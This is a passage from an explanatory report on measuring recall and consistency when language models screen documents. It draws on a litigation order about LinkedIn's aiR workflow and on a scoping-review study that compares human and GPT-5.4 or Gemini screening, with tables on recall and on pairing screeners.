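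The order doesn't bind other courts, and it endorses less than its reputation suggests. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that the plaintiffs never challenged the plan to let the tool make final decisions, so the judge didn't need to rule on how well it made them. Under the order, the plaintiffs must show that something is missing before they can see measurements of what the review missed, but only LinkedIn has the rejected documents needed to make those measurements. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want such figures to provide for them in the document protocol before the review begins.

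Some courts have required more validation when the parties disputed the method. In the Uber passenger assault and insulin pricing litigation, they rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone and ordered samples of all three groups in the table above. Forrest, who reports both cases, has advised the plaintiffs in each. The cases involved active learning, but the courts' reasoning applies equally to a language model because it concerns what a sample can detect.

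Search strings add a loss that none of these samples would measure if they covered only the documents that reached the review software.

Records of prompts may also matter. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling about an expert witness whose team used AI prompts to pick documents for her. Under the ruling, the prompts are part of the basis for her opinions, so the rules require her side to disclose them. Her team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

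### Screening abstracts for a research review

In a literature review, researchers screen titles and abstracts before reading articles in full. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) tested this step during their own review of how people interpret one another's gaze. The topic is hard to screen because many eye-tracking papers never discuss what a look means, while some relevant papers barely mention gaze.

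The search returned 5,291 records. The lead reviewer removed 4,160 based on their titles alone, which left 1,131 for the experiment. She then screened all of these, and four trained student assistants split the same records among themselves. ChatGPT and Gemini models screened them in seven more runs through their ordinary web interfaces. All the screenings used the same criteria and included an "unclear" option, which kept the record for a full reading.

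The lead reviewer later read 859 articles in full and found 316 eligible. The table shows how many of those each screener had kept.

| Screener | Records kept | Eligible records found |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four assistants | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time, first run | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 at a time, second run | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ten at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
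| GPT-5.4, all 1,131 at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 at a time | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 at a time | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 did as well as either human workflow when given the records in files of about 100, but it missed a third of the eligible records when given them all together. Gemini 3 did so badly in the same set-up that a random 59% of the records would have included nearly as many eligible ones. Stronger models were available by December 2026 and may handle long files better.

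The smallest groups did not give the best result, so the study doesn't support a rule that smaller groups are better. In the run with the smallest groups, GPT-5.4 also had to write a justification for every record. The order and grouping of items alone can change a judge's decisions, and Figalová and colleagues didn't vary one feature at a time.

Gemini 3 kept about 220 more records than GPT-5.4's first run but found 17 fewer eligible ones.

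### Equal scores from different records

The two GPT-5.4 runs with files of about 100 used the same prompt, files and settings. Their recall differed by one record out of 316, so a team that compared only the totals would have called the tool stable.

The runs disagreed about 94 of the 1,131 records, and 29 of those were eligible. The first run kept 14 of the 29, and the second kept the other 15. About one in ten of the eligible studies that GPT-5.4 could find were therefore kept or rejected depending on which run the researchers used.

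This instability differs from the ordinary error rate. Both runs missed the same 40 eligible records, and another run would probably miss most of them again. The other 29 were borderline, so any given run could find or miss them. In litigation, a document in the second group might reach the other side after one run but not after another, even if both runs had identical recall.

The web interface may have added to the variation between runs. The researchers kept its default settings and could not tell whether the provider had changed the model between runs. A team that calls a fixed model version directly, with the temperature at 0, can remove some of the variation. It should still run the judge twice on a sample and count the useful passages whose classification changes.

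Human screening was even less consistent. The lead reviewer and the assistants agreed on 72.8% of the records, while the two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 91.7%. This comparison favors the model because it compares agreement between two runs of one system with agreement between different people, and the lead reviewer was not asked to screen the same records twice.

### Records that nobody checked

All the recall figures in the screening study are probably too high. The lead reviewer tried to obtain an article only if at least one of four screeners had kept it: herself, the assistants, GPT-5.4's first run, or Gemini 3 with files of about 100 records. All four rejected the other 209 records, and nobody read those articles, so any eligible study among them was not counted as a miss.

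If ten of the 209 were eligible, the total would rise from 316 to 326, and the lead reviewer's recall would fall from 82.9% to 80.4%. The 4,160 records she removed by title could matter more. If 1% of those were also eligible, her recall across the whole review would be about 71%. These rates are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the data.

There is some direct evidence that papers were wrongly rejected. After the researchers had fixed the reading list, the GPT-5.4 run with groups of ten kept 13 of the 209 rejected papers. On a second look at the abstracts, 11 were clearly outside the review's scope, but the other two should have gone forward for a full reading.

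The rule also favors screeners that helped choose the reading list, because they get credit for eligible studies that only they kept. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later GPT-5.4 runs could not get this credit, so their recall may be understated relative to the others.

The results also favour the lead reviewer, who screened the records and then decided alone which articles were eligible. Of the seven eligible records that only one screener had voted to include, six were her choices. She may know the field best, but she may also have been more inclined to judge an article eligible on full reading if she had already thought it promising.

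The Redgrave study avoided the first problem because its expert sampled from the entire collection. This produced fewer positives, 73 against 316, and therefore wide intervals. A research team could combine the two methods by reading everything that any screener kept and a random sample of what all of them rejected. Here, it would have been practical to read all 209.

### What a second screener adds

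A common safeguard is to use two screeners and keep any record that either one selects. The table shows what this would have achieved in the screening study. Its last column gives the number of extra records to read for each extra eligible record found.

| Screeners | Records kept | Eligible records found, out of 316 | Extra records per extra find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer alone | 477 | 262 | – |
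| Lead reviewer and assistants | 647 | 310 | 3.5 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 648 | 307 | 3.8 |
| Lead reviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 762 | 310 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 493 | 261 | – |
| GPT-5.4, both runs | 548 | 276 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 820 | 295 | 9.6 |

Pairing the lead reviewer with the assistants raised recall from 83% to 98% and added 170 articles to the reading list. Figalová and colleagues stress that no other pair found as many eligible records with so little reading.

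Their comparison leaves out the time spent on screening. The assistants took 27 hours, plus about three hours of training, while the GPT-5.4 run needed 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. Using the model as the second screener would have missed three more eligible studies but saved more than a week of one person's half-time work. Many teams would accept that trade-off, but a team that couldn't risk missing three studies would want all three screeners.

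Running GPT-5.4 a second time was a much weaker safeguard than pairing it with the lead reviewer. The two runs jointly missed 12.7% of the eligible records, compared with about 3% expected if their errors had been independent. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 jointly missed 2.8%, close to the rate expected from independent errors. People and models seem to have overlooked different studies, whereas the two runs of the model largely missed the same ones.

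Leaving some records unchecked exaggerates this contrast. A study that both the lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 rejected could be counted only if the assistants or Gemini 3 had kept it, so the pair's true recall is likely to be below 97%. Their advantage over two runs of one model is large enough that it would probably remain if every record were checked.

The rule for combining decisions matters as much as the choice of screeners. In the Redgrave data, passing aiR's selections through the human team meant that a document needed approval from both, and recall dropped to 59.5%. Keeping every document that either approved would have given recall of at least 88%, the tool's own figure, but a longer list. A team that describes its process as "AI with human review" could be using either rule.

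### How the two fields differ

Neither litigation nor research has a fixed threshold for acceptable recall. Lawyers ask whether the search was reasonable and proportionate to the case. Forrest calls 76% arguably respectable and 37% plainly inadequate, so the range between them is open to argument. Researchers who claim to have summarised the evidence usually aim to find nearly all of it. Figalová and colleagues conclude from a recall of about 83% that a model should not exclude studies on its own without validation. The lead reviewer had the same recall, so by that standard a single human screener should not do so either.

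Errors also harm different people in research and in litigation. A research team that keeps an irrelevant abstract reads and discards one extra article, but if it rejects a relevant study, its own conclusions may be wrong. In litigation, the party that runs the review pays for the extra reading, while a missed document mainly hurts its opponent. The reviewing party may even benefit from the miss, unless the document surfaces later and a judge asks why it was absent. It therefore has less reason than a researcher to choose a low threshold, which is a good reason to agree on the threshold and the validation sample before anyone knows what the documents contain.

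Wrongly selected documents can do harm in litigation that they can't do in research. When a tool's decision is final, these documents go to the other side unless a later check for privilege or confidentiality holds them back. At aiR's precision of 28.6%, about seven in ten of the documents it selected were not responsive. A company might reasonably object to handing over thousands of unrelated internal emails. It would then need people to read the selected documents, which would lower recall, as the Redgrave team's labels did.

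In the research review, a person read every article that passed screening and could remove any that the screener had wrongly included, so a low threshold suited the task. Under LinkedIn's plan, the model made the final decision on responsiveness, and people checked samples. A litigant who lets the model decide must set the threshold with the final precision in mind, because no one will read every selected document to remove the irrelevant ones.
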